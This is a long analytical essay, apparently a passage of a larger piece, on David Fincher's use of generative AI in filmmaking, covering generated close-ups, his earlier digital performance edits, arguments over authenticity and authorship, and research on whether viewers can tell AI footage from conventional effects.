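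Enlarging a shot also can't change its angle. In a two-person conversation, the master often shows both actors from the side, while the coverage camera films one of them almost face on. If the master shows an actor in full profile, the far eye isn't in the image at any resolution. Distance also affects how a face looks. From six metres, the tip of the nose looks only about 2% larger relative to the ears than it really is, compared with about 10% from 1.2 metres. A face cropped from a distant shot therefore looks flatter than one filmed up close, and the software would have to reshape it.

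Extra cameras would help more than scans because they record the performance itself. A crew could hide a small camera in the set, or leave it in view and have an artist erase it afterwards. If that camera records the face at 819 pixels wide, the close-up needs about three pixels for each recorded one, instead of 49. Its shots wouldn't need good composition, because the software could reframe them. But adding cameras would make the plan more like an ordinary multi-camera shoot, and the more real close-up footage the crew has, the less it needs AI to make. Another compromise would be to film three takes of each coverage setup. In the example above, that would still save 88 of the 125 runs and give the software real close-ups of the same actors, in the same costumes and light.

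### Moving the camera after the shoot

Software can already take a finished video and make a version that seems to come from a different camera, at least at small sizes. A team from the video company Kuaishou and three Chinese universities, including the Chinese University of Hong Kong, presented one such system, *ReCamMaster*, in March 2025 (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2025). It adapts a diffusion model that normally generates video from written descriptions.

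The user supplies the original clip and a path for the new camera, with 12 numbers per frame that set the camera's position and direction. The program places the compressed frames of the original next to the noisy frames of the new video, and the network compares the two throughout as it removes the noise. This worked better than earlier systems' methods of feeding in the original. An image-matching program found 906,000 matching pixels between the originals and the new videos, compared with 574,000 and 521,000 when the team tried two of those methods in the same model.

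Fincher insists that he would never let a laptop place the camera, and a tool of this kind wouldn't require him to, since the user chooses the path. He could choose the angle of a close-up months after filming. However, the 12 numbers don't include the lens's focal length, so ReCamMaster's user can move a virtual camera towards an actor but can't ask for a longer lens, which cinematographers often use for close-ups. Bai and colleagues say that they could add lens settings with small changes.

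To train the network, the team needed pairs of videos that showed the same moment from two positions. Real pairs are very expensive to film, so the team made them in Unreal Engine 5, software for building video games. They placed animated characters in 40 detailed environments and surrounded each scene with ten moving cameras, producing 136,000 videos of 13,600 scenes. The network learned to turn the view from one randomly chosen camera into the view from another in the same scene. The team also added noise to the source video to reduce the difference between game footage and real footage.

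The researchers withheld either the whole original video or everything after its first frame in 40% of the training, so the network had to learn to generate what the original camera did not record. This is a sensible way to fill in the side of a building, but it is risky for a director who wants to keep an actor's performance, because the network will also fill in the unseen side of a face.

Bai and colleagues tested ReCamMaster on 1,000 ordinary clips with ten camera movements and compared it with three other systems. It did best on most of their measures. It scored 57.1 on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better, and the next best system scored 63.3. It also kept 42% more matching pixels than the next best system and followed the requested camera rotation more closely, though another system flickered very slightly less.

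These results don't show whether a generated close-up would be faithful to the actor's performance. The test clips had no second camera to compare with, so the scores measure whether the new view looks realistic and resembles the old one, not whether an eyebrow rises as far as the actor raised it. The game scenes do have real second views, but only of animated characters.

In the demonstration closest to Fincher's plan, the team moved the virtual camera towards the subject. They describe this as a way to enlarge part of a video and note that more details appear. They show example frames but give no measurement of whether the details are correct.

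Resolution is a more obvious limit. The developers trained ReCamMaster on video 672 pixels wide. At that size, a face in a close-up would be about 235 pixels across, barely more than the 205 it spans in the original 8,192-pixel master. A second program would have to enlarge the close-up about six times for a 4,096-pixel picture. The dubbing researchers found it hard to enlarge even a dubbed mouth with existing programs. Bai and colleagues also report that the system draws hands poorly, which matters for actors who drink, smoke or touch their faces, and that it is slow because it processes the whole original clip.

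ReCapture, a competing method, adjusts the model separately for each clip. Bai and colleagues consider this impractical for most people, but a film production with months of post-production would have time for it. The production could adjust the model on every take of the scene and on scans of the cast.

Video models have also improved a lot since March 2025, and I don't expect the 672-pixel limit to last. Better models will produce sharper and steadier faces, but they still can't recover a movement that left no trace in the footage, so the choice of cameras for the shoot would still matter.

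A studio could test the proposal by filming a master and a real close-up of the same take with two cameras, then generating a close-up from the master alone and comparing the two close-ups. If an editor who knew the actor well preferred the generated version, or couldn't tell them apart, Fincher would have a much stronger case. If the actor's eyes did something different in the generated version, he would know what he would lose by skipping the extra takes.

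### Would the actor have played the close-up that way?

Even a perfect reconstruction would only recover what the actor did in the master, which may not be what the actor would have done in a close-up. Film actors commonly adjust to the size of the shot. In a wide shot they rely more on the body and voice, and some hold back a difficult emotion because they know the camera will come closer later. In a close-up they tend to do less, because a small movement of the eyes is enough. A close-up made from a master could therefore show a performance that is too broad for the shot. An artist could tone the expression down with software, but would then be making a choice that had belonged to the actor.

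Fincher replies that the movement stays human. He is right about his published examples, which all concern the body. A master shot records very well how somebody crosses a room or takes off a coat, so AI doesn't need to invent it. But a close-up is mostly about the eyes and mouth, which a master shot records in the least detail. His answer therefore works for a waist-up shot but is weak for a close-up.

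If actors knew that no coverage was coming, they could play the master with the later close-ups in mind, and a director with 25 takes could ask for several of them to be quieter. Some actors might prefer this, because in a master both play the full scene to each other, whereas during coverage one often stands off camera, repeatedly feeding lines to the other. A performance from the tenth run may also be fresher than one from the hundredth, though a director who believes in repetition might disagree. But a quiet reading that suits the close-up may look flat from across the room, so Fincher might end up filming some takes for the master and others for the close-ups, which would offset part of the reduction in takes.

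A director can also film fewer takes without AI by letting the scene play in the master. In an interview that MovieMaker reported, Fincher praised Buster Keaton for doing this and called it "playing without a net". He described the insert, a close shot of some detail, as often "a crutch", because it lets a director make things prettier or more controlled. Leaving out the closer shots would save the same 100 runs in the example, but Fincher would lose that control. Generated close-ups would let him regain it after the actors had finished, which is probably a large part of their appeal.

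## Is this different from the digital changes Fincher made before?

Fincher has been altering performances on computers for more than twenty years. Before *Cliff Booth*, he joined takes, tidied wigs and steadied shots, and he once replaced an actor's whole face without AI. The difference now is that software can produce part of a visible performance, such as the movement of a mouth, that his editors previously had to find in the footage. His past work is a good defence of some uses of AI, but not all of them.

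### Editing inside the frame

Fincher shot most of *Zodiac* (2007) on the Viper, an early digital cinema camera, and used film only for high-speed shots that the Viper couldn't capture. His editors Angus Wall and Kirk Baxter discussed their methods in StudioDaily's *On Working with Fincher, Splitting the Screen, and Editing* (2011). On *Panic Room* (2002), combining two takes in one frame meant scanning two pieces of negative and paying an outside company to join them. By *The Social Network* (2010), an assistant could do it in the cutting room. Baxter was sure *The Social Network* contained hundreds of these joins.

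The technique is a *split screen*, which *Perfect Your Dialogue Scenes with the “Fincher Effect”* (Boone, 2018) describes. The camera stays still during filming. The editor then lays one take over another, outlines one actor, softens the edge of the outline, and moves that actor earlier or later in time. The two people in the finished shot may come from different takes, or from one take with the pause between their lines shortened. Baxter, whom Boone quotes, said there was a 99% chance that he had done this to any shot with more than one actor.

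Many of the resulting exchanges between actors never happened. Wall said that Fincher might film 30 takes and keep 23. If two actors stay in their own halves of the frame, the editor can pair any of one actor's takes with any of the other's. That gives 23 × 23 = 529 pairings, only 23 of which the actors played together. The method fails when the light keeps changing, as Wall found with the nightclub scene in *The Social Network*.

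The editors also moved voices between takes. Baxter told StudioDaily that he checked every reading of a line, chose the one that sounded best, and laid it over the take that looked best. On *Gone Girl* (2014), for which Fincher shot 500 hours of footage, Baxter would take the sound from a good close-up and lay it over the wide shot, as he explained in fxguide's *Maintaining the mystery*. Fincher now extends this practice with lip replacement. Previously, the borrowed reading had to fit the filmed lips reasonably well, unless the mouth was too small or too far turned away for anyone to notice a mismatch.

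For *Gone Girl*, Fincher also recorded a 6K image larger than the picture he intended to show, so the editors could change the framing. If the recording is 6,144 pixels wide and the finished picture 4,096, an editor can move the frame up to 1,024 pixels left or right of centre. Baxter valued this because he could choose a take for its acting and correct the camerawork afterwards.

For *The Killer* (2023), Fincher did the reverse and made steady shots shaky. His cinematographer, Erik Messerschmidt, had considered a device that would imitate a handheld camera during filming. Fincher preferred to add the movement later and decide "exactly how much shake I want", according to Deep Fried Movies' *The Killer cinematographer Erik Messerschmidt* (2024). Filmmaker Magazine's *Shutter Angles* reports that the film's wide-screen lens and glass filter effects were also added in post-production.

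Even the wig repairs on *Cliff Booth* have precedents. Russell's *Beyond Limits*, an essay on Fincher's technology, lists changes visible in published breakdowns of Fincher's recent films, including removing loose hairs from wigs, erasing blinks, shifting an actor by a few inches, and replacing faces and bodies.

### One actor's face on another's body

The most drastic of these earlier changes is in *The Social Network*. Armie Hammer plays both Winklevoss twins, but Josh Pence stood in for one of them on set. Fincher then had Lola Visual Effects replace Pence's face with Hammer's.

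AWN's *Helping Fincher Build His 'Social Network'* describes the process. Fincher edited the scene and picked the take he wanted. Wearing headphones, Hammer then watched that take on a monitor and performed the other twin's part while four cameras filmed his face. The crew matched the lighting of the original shot, and Fincher directed Hammer closely so that the twins would differ slightly. Each shot took 10 to 20 minutes to capture.

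Lola's artists tracked Pence's head using about half a dozen dots on his face. They projected the footage of Hammer onto a three-dimensional scan of Hammer's face, attached it to the tracked head, and blended in the skin. They did this for 20 shots, and nearly 100 more needed split-screen work with Hammer.

Edson Williams, who supervised the work, stressed that the face was not computer-generated. "You're projecting real skin onto geometry," he said in American Cinematographer's *With Friends Like These* (2010). Hammer made the expressions himself, in a different room and at a later date, and they replaced Pence's. A making-of documentary gave Pence some credit, and Sperling (2011), in *‘Social Network’ continues its push*, quoted a tribute to his willingness to work "knowing his face was never going to be visible".

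Anyone who objects to AI because it breaks up an actor's performance therefore has to explain why Fincher's earlier digital work with Hammer was acceptable. One possible answer is that Hammer had to turn up and act every shot.

### The leather jacket in "Se7en"

Before *Cliff Booth*, Fincher had used AI to repair *Se7en* (1995) for its 4K restoration, which opened in IMAX cinemas in January 2025. He described one repair in *The Most Thrillingly Stupid Fix in the World* (Nemiroff, 2025), an interview with the film site Collider. SlashFilm's *David Fincher Used AI In Se7en's 4K Release* reproduces his account.

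In a scene where two characters meet in a bar, Fincher had 14 or 15 takes of each setup, but the take with the best performance had a bad camera move. When an actor shifted position, the camera panned after him too late and too far, showing more of the bar than Fincher wanted. Fincher used the take for its acting, and the pan stayed in the film for thirty years.

To remove the pan, his team needed a single fixed view for the whole shot. They could take a still background from the end of the pan, where the camera had come to rest. But at the beginning, the camera was pointing elsewhere and the edge of the frame cut off one actor's shoulder. A fixed view would have to include that shoulder, which the camera hadn't recorded. The actor was wearing a black leather jacket, so the artists couldn't fill the gap with a flat colour. They needed to know how the shoulder met the sleeve and how the leather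 creased.

The team took three or four earlier shots that showed the jacket well and fed them to an AI tool, which produced the missing part. They composited the result with the background from the end of the pan. Fincher called this "the most thrillingly stupid fix in the world", because the work would have failed if anyone noticed it.

Fincher might not have needed AI if he had recorded spare image around the frame, as he did on *Gone Girl*. If the missing shoulder had fallen within that margin, an editor could have recovered it by moving the frame.

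The restoration also improved some badly out-of-focus shots of Kevin Spacey behind the grille of a police car. Fincher said his team used AI to separate Spacey from the grille and improve the image, although it remained soft, according to TheWrap's *David Fincher Details How He Embraced AI to Enhance ‘Se7en’ 4K Remaster*. In another scene, the higher resolution exposed a white card that the crew had put outside a window to reflect light. Fincher covered it with a city view and drizzle, he told Bahr (2025) in *“Se7en” Turns 30, Gets A Special Restoration From David Fincher*. Bahr's article doesn't attribute that change to AI.

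SlashFilm described Fincher at the time as a vocal opponent of AI, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks. In a 2023 GQ interview, which SlashFilm's *Why Director David Fincher Isn't Worried About AI* summarises, he called AI a "really powerful tool" and said he had used it on *The Killer*. Michael Fassbender had recorded a few lines of narration on an iPhone somewhere with poor acoustics. The team processed them using hours of his other narration and got a clean recording that still had "the music of his voice".

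### Where does the recorded image end?

When an editor moves, stabilises or resizes a shot, the computer calculates each new pixel y as a weighted average of recorded pixels:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights w depend on where the picture has moved. If it moves half a pixel sideways, for example, each new pixel is half of one recorded pixel plus half of its neighbour. A split screen uses the same kind of sum at its softened edge, where the computer adds a share a of one take to a share 1 − a of the other.

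A generative model calculates something different:

y = f(x, θ)

Here x is the footage supplied to the model, and θ is the set of numbers the model learned from its training examples. Training the same program on other pictures would probably change the creases in the *Se7en* jacket, even if the artists supplied the same three or four shots. It would not change a split screen, which involves no training.

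The table applies this distinction to Fincher's work. Its last column shows whether each change affects what the actor appears to do, which is a separate question.

| Case | Where the altered image comes from | Effect on the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing and stabilising, *Gone Girl* | Recorded pixels, moved | None |
| Added camera shake, *The Killer* | Recorded pixels, moved in a pattern the camera never followed | None |
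| Split screens, *The Social Network* | Recorded pixels from two takes | Changes who reacts to what, and when |
| Hammer's face on Pence, *The Social Network* | Pixels recorded separately, then reshaped to fit | Replaces one actor's expressions with another's |
| Sharpened shots, *Se7en* | Recorded pixels, probably with some estimated detail | Small, if the added detail is right |
| Leather jacket, *Se7en* | Generated, with other shots as a guide | Almost none |
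| Lip replacement, *Cliff Booth* | Generated mouth in a recorded face | Changes how the actor appears to speak |
| Inserted actors, *Cliff Booth* | Unknown | Unknown |

Sharpening is the hardest case to classify. A simple filter exaggerates contrast that is already in the image, while an AI model can add an eyelash because the faces in its training data had eyelashes. Separating Spacey from the grille is also hard to classify. The software may have identified which pixels belonged to him without inventing any, but Fincher says his team also "rendered" the result, which may or may not mean that the software generated new pixels.

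Fassbender's narration is a similar case in sound. He supplied the words and the timing, and the software rebuilt the tone of his voice.

The two columns often differ. The jacket is generated but barely affects the acting, whereas a split screen uses only real footage to create an exchange that never happened between two people. Generated pixels in a shot are therefore a poor guide to whether the performance is authentic. Lip replacement stands out because it both generates pixels and changes the acting. None of Fincher's earlier repairs clearly did both to a visible face.

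### Three arguments for using AI

In the *Los Angeles Times*, Fincher combined two arguments that are easier to judge separately. One is that film has always changed. Landymore quotes him asking whether it should now "go back to celluloid".

Fincher's career supports this argument well. An outside company joined takes for *Panic Room*, but an assistant with a computer later took over that kind of work, and few viewers would want the old method back for its own sake. New tools can also be used alongside old ones. Franklin quotes him saying that he shot, edited and coloured *Cliff Booth* digitally, then transferred it to film for the look.

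But small changes can add up to a large one. A split screen changes when an actor reacts. Face replacement changes whose expression appears, though somebody still has to perform it. A digital replica needs no performance for the scene. Someone can accept the first two and still reject the third. The people who complained about *Cliff Booth* mostly objected to how particular shots looked, and did not ask filmmakers to stop developing new techniques.

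In that interview, Fincher also argues, "Well, it exists. Should we not use it?" But a tool's existence shows only that a director could use it. Colourising software exists too, and that doesn't oblige Fincher to colourise *Mank*, his black-and-white film of 2020. He doesn't follow the principle himself, and evidently judges tools by what they do to a film. While restoring *Se7en*, he told Bahr that he was "very against the idea of changing any of the content" and wanted the film to remain a document of its time. TheWrap quotes him saying that there are "certain lines that can't be crossed".

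The sentence is more convincing as a demand for reasons. If a tool can correct an actor's eye colour and nobody can say what harm that does, refusing to use it looks like superstition. Critics then have to name a harm, and several of them can.

Fincher's best argument is about control. Landymore, who is generally hostile to the film, concedes that Fincher presents AI as a way to pay more attention to detail. That fits Fincher's taste, since Russell quotes him praising the computer-controlled camera moves in *Panic Room* because they were "so personality-free" and gave no sense of a person pushing the camera.

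Fincher's control depends on the task. He could adjust the amount of shake in *The Killer* until it was right. With a generated mouth, he supplies the sound and the software fills in thousands of details he never specified. He can reject the result and ask for another, but he can only correct what he notices. If AI caused the faults viewers reported in *Cliff Booth*, he seems to have missed some of them.

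Fincher could fairly answer that directors have always worked this way. He asks for 30 takes and chooses one, rather than specifying how every muscle in an actor's face should move. Generating 30 mouths and choosing one is similar, except that a program produces the variations instead of somebody who has thought about the character.

### Who made it, and did the actor do it?

That exception leads to the objection about authorship, because if a model learned from other people's films, the details the director didn't specify come partly from their work. Fincher made much the same criticism in 2023, when he told GQ that AI images by his photographer friends always looked like "a low-rent version" of the cinematographer Roger Deakins, and that he could see what the software was drawing on. He added that people respond to "the personal bent" in art.

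Fincher's practice partly answers this. For the jacket, he supplied images from his own film and judged the result against them, so little of the generic leather in the training data could show up in it. The crease in a sleeve also seems unlikely to carry much of anyone's personal style. The risk of borrowing someone's style is much greater when a model generates a street or a whole figure from a written description.

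Russell raises a different worry about authorship, that so much adjustment leaves a film "hermetic" and "overly controlled". He thinks this had already happened on *Mank*. The late pan in *Se7en* recorded a camera operator reacting to an actor who moved, and some viewers value accidents like that. Fincher does too, up to a point. He told Bahr that he didn't want to remove the roughness that gives an old film its character. He did remove some camera jiggles near the end of *Se7en*, because they distracted from the camera's role in those shots as an all-seeing observer. Directors often make technical changes for dramatic reasons like this.

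The objection about authenticity is harder for Fincher to answer. When a character breaks down on screen, the scene affects viewers partly because they believe an actor did this, with this face and voice, at one moment. With lip replacement, no actor's face moved quite as the audience sees it, and software may have generated the trembling lip that a viewer admires.

Fincher answers that a performance is material to be shaped. "We're working with plasticine," he said on the podcast, contrasting it with marble. He told his editors to choose what was best for the eye and what was best for the ear, both of which the actor had given him. Filmmakers have never promised that a scene happened in one piece, and audiences don't complain about the 529 possible conversations in a split screen, mostly because they don't know about them.

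This is convincing when the same actor spoke the line well in another take and the new lip movements closely follow the original ones. It is less convincing when the lip movements are a statistical guess, and it fails for an inserted actor who never performed the scene, because that actor supplied no material to shape.

His claim on 28 November that AI isn't "hurting cinema", which The Playlist reported, is broader than any of this. Careful repairs in his own films could support the claim that AI needn't hurt a film. But one director's work can't settle whether AI hurts cinema, because that also depends on what less careful directors and cheaper productions do with it, and on whether audiences stop trusting what they see actors do.

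### Other directors

Franklin names Steven Soderbergh as another director who has embraced AI. Martin Scorsese has praised an AI start-up and now uses the technology for storyboards, according to a Futurism headline listed under Landymore's December article. Storyboards are drawings used to plan shots, so Scorsese's use doesn't put generated images on screen or alter a performance.

Ben Affleck has moved further on AI than most. In November 2024 he called it a "craftsman at best" and said that art is "knowing when to stop" (Berger, 2024, *Ben Affleck says AI can't 'replace human beings making films'*). Even then he expected it to take over the more laborious parts of filmmaking. Netflix has since paid $587 million for his company InterPositive, a figure Lopez takes from Variety. His remark about stopping applies rather well to Fincher, who told Entertainment Weekly that the *Se7en* restoration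 took over a year and could have taken twice as long if he'd had his way (reported by TheWrap). Budgets and deadlines used to end that kind of work, but they limit it less when repairs are cheaper.

Brady Corbet faced a smaller version of the *Cliff Booth* dispute in January 2025. His editor on *The Brutalist* had used AI voice software to correct Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian pronunciation, partly by blending in sounds from the editor's voice. Corbet said the performances were entirely the actors' own and that the software had refined only certain vowels and letters. Brody won the Academy Award for best actor two months later, so the voters evidently didn't think the corrections disqualified him.

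Guillermo del Toro told NPR in October 2025 that, when asked for his position on generative AI, he had replied that he would "rather die" than use it. He was promoting *Frankenstein*, which he had also made for Netflix, so the company's directors don't all agree about the technology.

James Cameron made a narrower distinction in a CBS interview the following month. His *Avatar* films use computers to turn actors' recorded movements and expressions into blue-skinned aliens, which he regards as a way of preserving acting. He called generating an actor and a performance from a written prompt "horrifying". By that standard, Hammer's second twin is plainly acceptable, and Fincher's lip replacement probably is too, since an actor performed both takes.

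## What did viewers see, and can anyone tell AI from other effects?

Viewers who complained about *Cliff Booth* said that some shots look wrong and blamed generative AI. Viewers can judge well whether a shot looks wrong, but identifying the cause just by watching is much harder. Ordinary visual effects and stunt work can produce most of the faults they reported. In large tests, people distinguish generated clips from real ones more accurately than chance, but not accurately enough to determine the cause of a single odd shot.

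### The accusations

Patrick Tomasso gave the most specific list: faces that change mid-scene, "goofy physics", "garbling of fine lines" and "full body performance swaps", as well as AI-made signs, fire and traffic. He named no scenes in the post that Landymore quotes, and "fine lines" could mean wires, reins, hair or the creases in a face.

The quoted remark by the X user who claims to work in visual effects doesn't describe a particular shot. Tomasso posted his list in reply to this user about two hours later, based on the posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting. Tomasso had been to a screening, but the two complaints come from the same conversation, so they aren't fully independent.

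The *Next Best Picture* critic, whose review The A.V. Club quotes, also called the generative AI an eyesore. In the quoted passage, the critic doesn't say which scenes they meant.

In *AI is the least of Cliff Booth's problems*, Lambie (2026) describes Scott Caan's character falling from a roof onto a horse and somehow turning from his back to a riding position on the way down. Lambie counts this as a clear use of generative AI.

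As far as press accounts show, nobody on the production has confirmed that AI caused any of these faults, though some of what Fincher has disclosed is similar to what has been alleged.

| What viewers reported | What else could cause it | Nearest thing the production has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces that change within a scene | A stunt double, new make-up, older methods of face replacement or de-ageing | Lip replacement, in shots nobody has identified |
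| Implausible movement, including the fall | An erased wire, two joined takes, a change of speed | Nothing |
| Garbled fine lines | Video compression, noise reduction, motion blur | Wig repairs |
| Whole-body swaps | A stunt double with a replaced face, an animated double | Actors inserted into scenes, by an unknown method |
| Artificial signs, fire and traffic | Painted signs, simulated fire, cars added by hand | Nothing |
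| Wagon riders facing away from the horses | A joke, a stunt, a compositing mistake | Nothing |

In *Twórca kontynuacji Pewnego razu w… Hollywood nie ma problemu z AI*, Piwoński (2026) reports that Fincher said he used AI to correct how wigs moved. These repairs may be related to the lines, because software that redraws moving hair can easily smear the strands. Tomasso doesn't mention hair, though.

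### Why generated video has these faults

A video model learns by trying to reproduce real footage, and its training penalty is usually an average over the whole picture:

L = (1/N) · Σ (vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)²

Here N is the number of values in the picture, vᵢ is the correct value at one point, and v̂ᵢ is the network's estimate. A rein two pixels wide and 300 long covers 600 of the 921,600 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 frame, or 0.065%. If the network loses the rein or attaches it to the wrong horse, its penalty rises very little, but a viewer may spot the mistake at once.

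Thin objects are harder still because most video models work on a compressed version of the picture. Wan 2.1, which Alibaba released in 2025, reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames from 768 numbers (64 pixels × three colours × four frames) to 16. A telephone wire or wheel spoke narrower than eight pixels shares each block's 16 numbers with whatever is behind it, so it may come out broken or wavy.

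The physics goes wrong because the model has learned which movements look likely but doesn't calculate weight or track which objects are fastened together. Faces change for a similar reason, as with the identity drift in lip replacement. If an artist generates several shots separately, each starts from different random noise, and only the reference pictures keep the face consistent.

AI has more chances to make mistakes in scenes with traffic or crowds. A car that passes behind a lamp post has to look like the same car when it reappears, and a busy street requires this dozens of times. Michigan Public's *AI's getting better at faking crowds. Here's why that's cause for concern* (2025) describes crowds as a long-standing technical challenge for AI companies. Its example is a Will Smith concert video in which viewers spotted odd fingers and faces in the audience.

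Many people concluded that the crowd in Smith's video was fake, but the writer Andy Baio traced the pictures to real audiences at Smith's concerts. Smith's team had apparently used AI to animate real photographs, and YouTube's processing had made the result look worse. Viewers had correctly detected AI but misjudged what it had done, and people judging *Cliff Booth* could make the same mistake.

### Which faults are good evidence of AI?

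A fault is good evidence of AI only if it is much more common in AI shots than in others:

odds after seeing the fault = odds before × P(fault | AI) / P(fault | no AI)

Meaningless lettering is stronger evidence of AI than fake-looking fire. An artist who makes a shop sign types the words, so they may be misspelled but will still be made of real letters, whereas artists have been making unconvincing fire on computers for decades. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the odds that a given street shot contains generated material are one to four, or 20%. If meaningless lettering is 20 times as common in generated shots as in others, a garbled sign raises the odds to five to one, or 83%. If fake-looking fire is only twice as common, it raises them to one to two, or 33%.

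Lambie thought the blood and muzzle flashes looked like a video game, but he couldn't tell whether they were AI or "old-fashioned CGI".

Caan's fall is better evidence of AI than the fire, but it isn't conclusive. If the roof is four metres up and the horse's back is at 1.5 metres, the fall lasts about 0.7 seconds, or 17 frames. A body that is already rotating when it leaves the roof can easily make a quarter turn in that time. One that starts turning halfway down has to twist as a falling cat does or be pulled by something. On a film set, the pull often comes from a wire that an artist later erases. Joining two takes could also make the body pivot unnaturally. If Lambie describes the shot correctly, it looks wrong, but a stunt rig could explain that as well as AI could.

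Whole-body swaps are also weak evidence of AI, at least in a film about a stuntman played by a 62-year-old. Productions routinely use doubles for dangerous action, and Fincher had another actor's face put on Josh Pence's body in *The Social Network* without AI.

### The wagon in the trailer

The trailer shows two people riding a wagon backwards. Landymore writes that they seem to be holding the reins of horses that are behind them. He presents this as an example of the AI that Tomasso said was visible in the trailer, and links to a post by another X user. AI is only one of several possible explanations.

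| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A model generated the shot, or the wagon and riders | No camera footage of the wagon; reins that end in mid-air; spokes that change in number |
| An artist placed separately filmed riders on the wagon, with or without AI | Separate footage of the riders; shadows that don't match |
| An artist flipped or misplaced part of an ordinary composite | Camera footage in which the riders face the horses |
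| The riders really sat backwards, for a joke or a stunt | An unaltered take that shows the same thing; a scene that explains it |
| The horses belong to another wagon, and this one's team is out of frame | A wider view, or the frames just before and after |

An accident on set is the least likely explanation. A crew working for a director who does dozens of takes would have noticed two people seated the wrong way round behind live horses. If the riders really sat like that, they almost certainly did it on purpose. A joke or stunt is plausible in a comedy thriller about a stuntman.

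If the riders' direction is a mistake, AI is the more likely cause. An artist building the shot by hand would work on the riders and horses separately, perhaps for days, and would have to miss the error the whole time. A model generates the whole arrangement in minutes, and a plausible wagon with its riders facing the wrong way is the kind of error it makes. But people still had to approve the shot for the trailer, which makes a deliberate choice somewhat more likely.

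Wagon wheels that seem to turn backwards would not show whether a shot used AI. The effect has appeared on film since the silent era, because the camera records only 24 frames a second. A wheel with 12 spokes looks the same after every 30 degrees of turning, so if it turns 28 degrees between frames, it appears to have turned back by two. For a wheel 1.2 metres across, this happens at roughly 14 to 27 kilometres an hour, a range that includes many trotting and cantering speeds.

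The quickest check is to watch the scene in the film, where the dialogue or the next shot may explain the seating. The original camera footage and the list of effects work for that shot would settle the matter, but only the production has them. Studying the trailer more closely is of limited use because online copies are heavily compressed and trailers sometimes contain unfinished effects.

### How well do people do in tests?

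The largest recent test of human judges is in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). Three reviewers judged each of 1,812 real videos and 16,038 videos from nine AI generators as "real", "uncertain" or "generated", and could consult a sheet of 16 still frames. They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones. Some of the other 28.1% of judgments on real videos were "uncertain", so reviewers mistook real videos for generated ones at most 28.1% of the time.

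Reviewers recognised videos from some generators far more often than videos from others, so the average is a poor guide to any one generator. Older research is less encouraging. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 57% for video, which was not clearly better than guessing.

The proportion of AI footage in a film differs from that in most laboratory tests. The table applies the reviewers' rates to a film of 1,000 shots and counts every real clip they did not call real as a false alarm.

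| Shots that contain AI | AI shots flagged | Other shots flagged, at most | Share of flags that are right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 267 | 10% |
| 300 | 181 | 197 | 48% |
| 500 | 302 | 141 | 68% |

A viewer whose accusations of AI are mostly right in a film full of it could, with the same skill, be mostly wrong in a film with only a little. The people who complained about *Cliff Booth* probably did better than the table suggests, because they singled out only the shots that looked worst. That approach reduces false alarms but also misses more of the AI.

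Detection software can't easily settle which shots used AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. The open-source video detectors scored 50% lower than on older test sets, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Commercial programs did better but still fell short of expert human analysts. A finished film is especially hard to test because many detectors look for faint statistical patterns in the pixels. Fincher transferred *Cliff Booth* to film stock and back for the look, and the added grain could hide such patterns or make untouched shots seem suspicious.

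### Do these tests apply to a film?

The tests mostly use clips that are either wholly generated or wholly real, whereas the AI work Fincher has described changes part of a filmed shot. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) comes closer to his case. It showed people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, six of which used *outpainting*, in which a model extends real footage beyond its original edges. Fincher's repair of the leather jacket in *Se7en* was this kind of work. But an extended background gives viewers a much larger area to inspect than a pair of lips, and participants could replay each clip as often as they liked, which viewers in an IMAX cinema can't do.

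*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) is better suited to studying faults of movement. The researchers made each AI clip from the first frame of a real one and a written description of the scene, so the two clips started out looking the same and viewers had to rely mainly on what happened next. Each person watched ten real and ten generated clips, each five seconds long. When people answered "AI-generated", the researchers asked what had looked unrealistic, so anyone who mistook a real clip for AI had to find a fault in it too. A detailed list of faults like Tomasso's is useful because others can check it, but people can also produce one when their verdict is wrong.

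The most serious gap is that these researchers asked participants to tell AI clips from real footage, while the hard part in *Cliff Booth* is telling AI from conventional effects. Someone who can tell that a fire isn't real may not know whether a model generated it or an artist simulated it. People who work in visual effects should be better at this than the public, so the X user's claimed profession is relevant, but the user doesn't name a shot that a colleague could examine to check the judgment.

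A production could test quite cheaply whether people can tell AI from other effects. It could ask effects artists and ordinary viewers to sort perhaps 20 shots made with AI, 20 with conventional effects and 20 with neither. If the artists reliably separated AI from the other effects, complaints like Tomasso's would deserve much more weight as evidence that AI caused the problems they describe.

### What does suspicion do to a viewer?

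People watch differently when they are looking for AI. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants first watched 20 short videos to understand them, then took a break and watched another 20 to say which were AI-generated. Half the videos in each part were generated. Somebody at a preview is mostly doing the first task, while somebody replaying the trailer after reading about the complaints is doing the second.

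The wagon seems to have come to light in that second way. Judging by its number, the post that Landymore links to went up about nine and a half hours after Tomasso's most widely quoted post. A trailer had been public since at least 21 September. If the wagon was in that version, viewers had two months to notice it before the press reported on it.

Believing that AI made something also lowers people's opinion of it. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-generated paintings with labels that randomly credited either a human or an AI. People rated the paintings higher for beauty, depth and worth when the label credited a human. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments and also found that people rated art lower when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they couldn't tell it from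 human work and even when they believed a human had collaborated on it. That collaboration resembles Fincher's account of his method.

These experiments used still pictures and definite labels, so a rumour could have a smaller effect on how viewers judge a film of almost two and a half hours. The effect could also be larger, because viewers who hunt for bad shots have less attention left for the story. Opinions from Netflix subscribers who watch after 23 December will be less informative about the images than the first reviews, since many of them will have read that the film is full of AI. They may also see different images if the production repairs shots before the streaming release.

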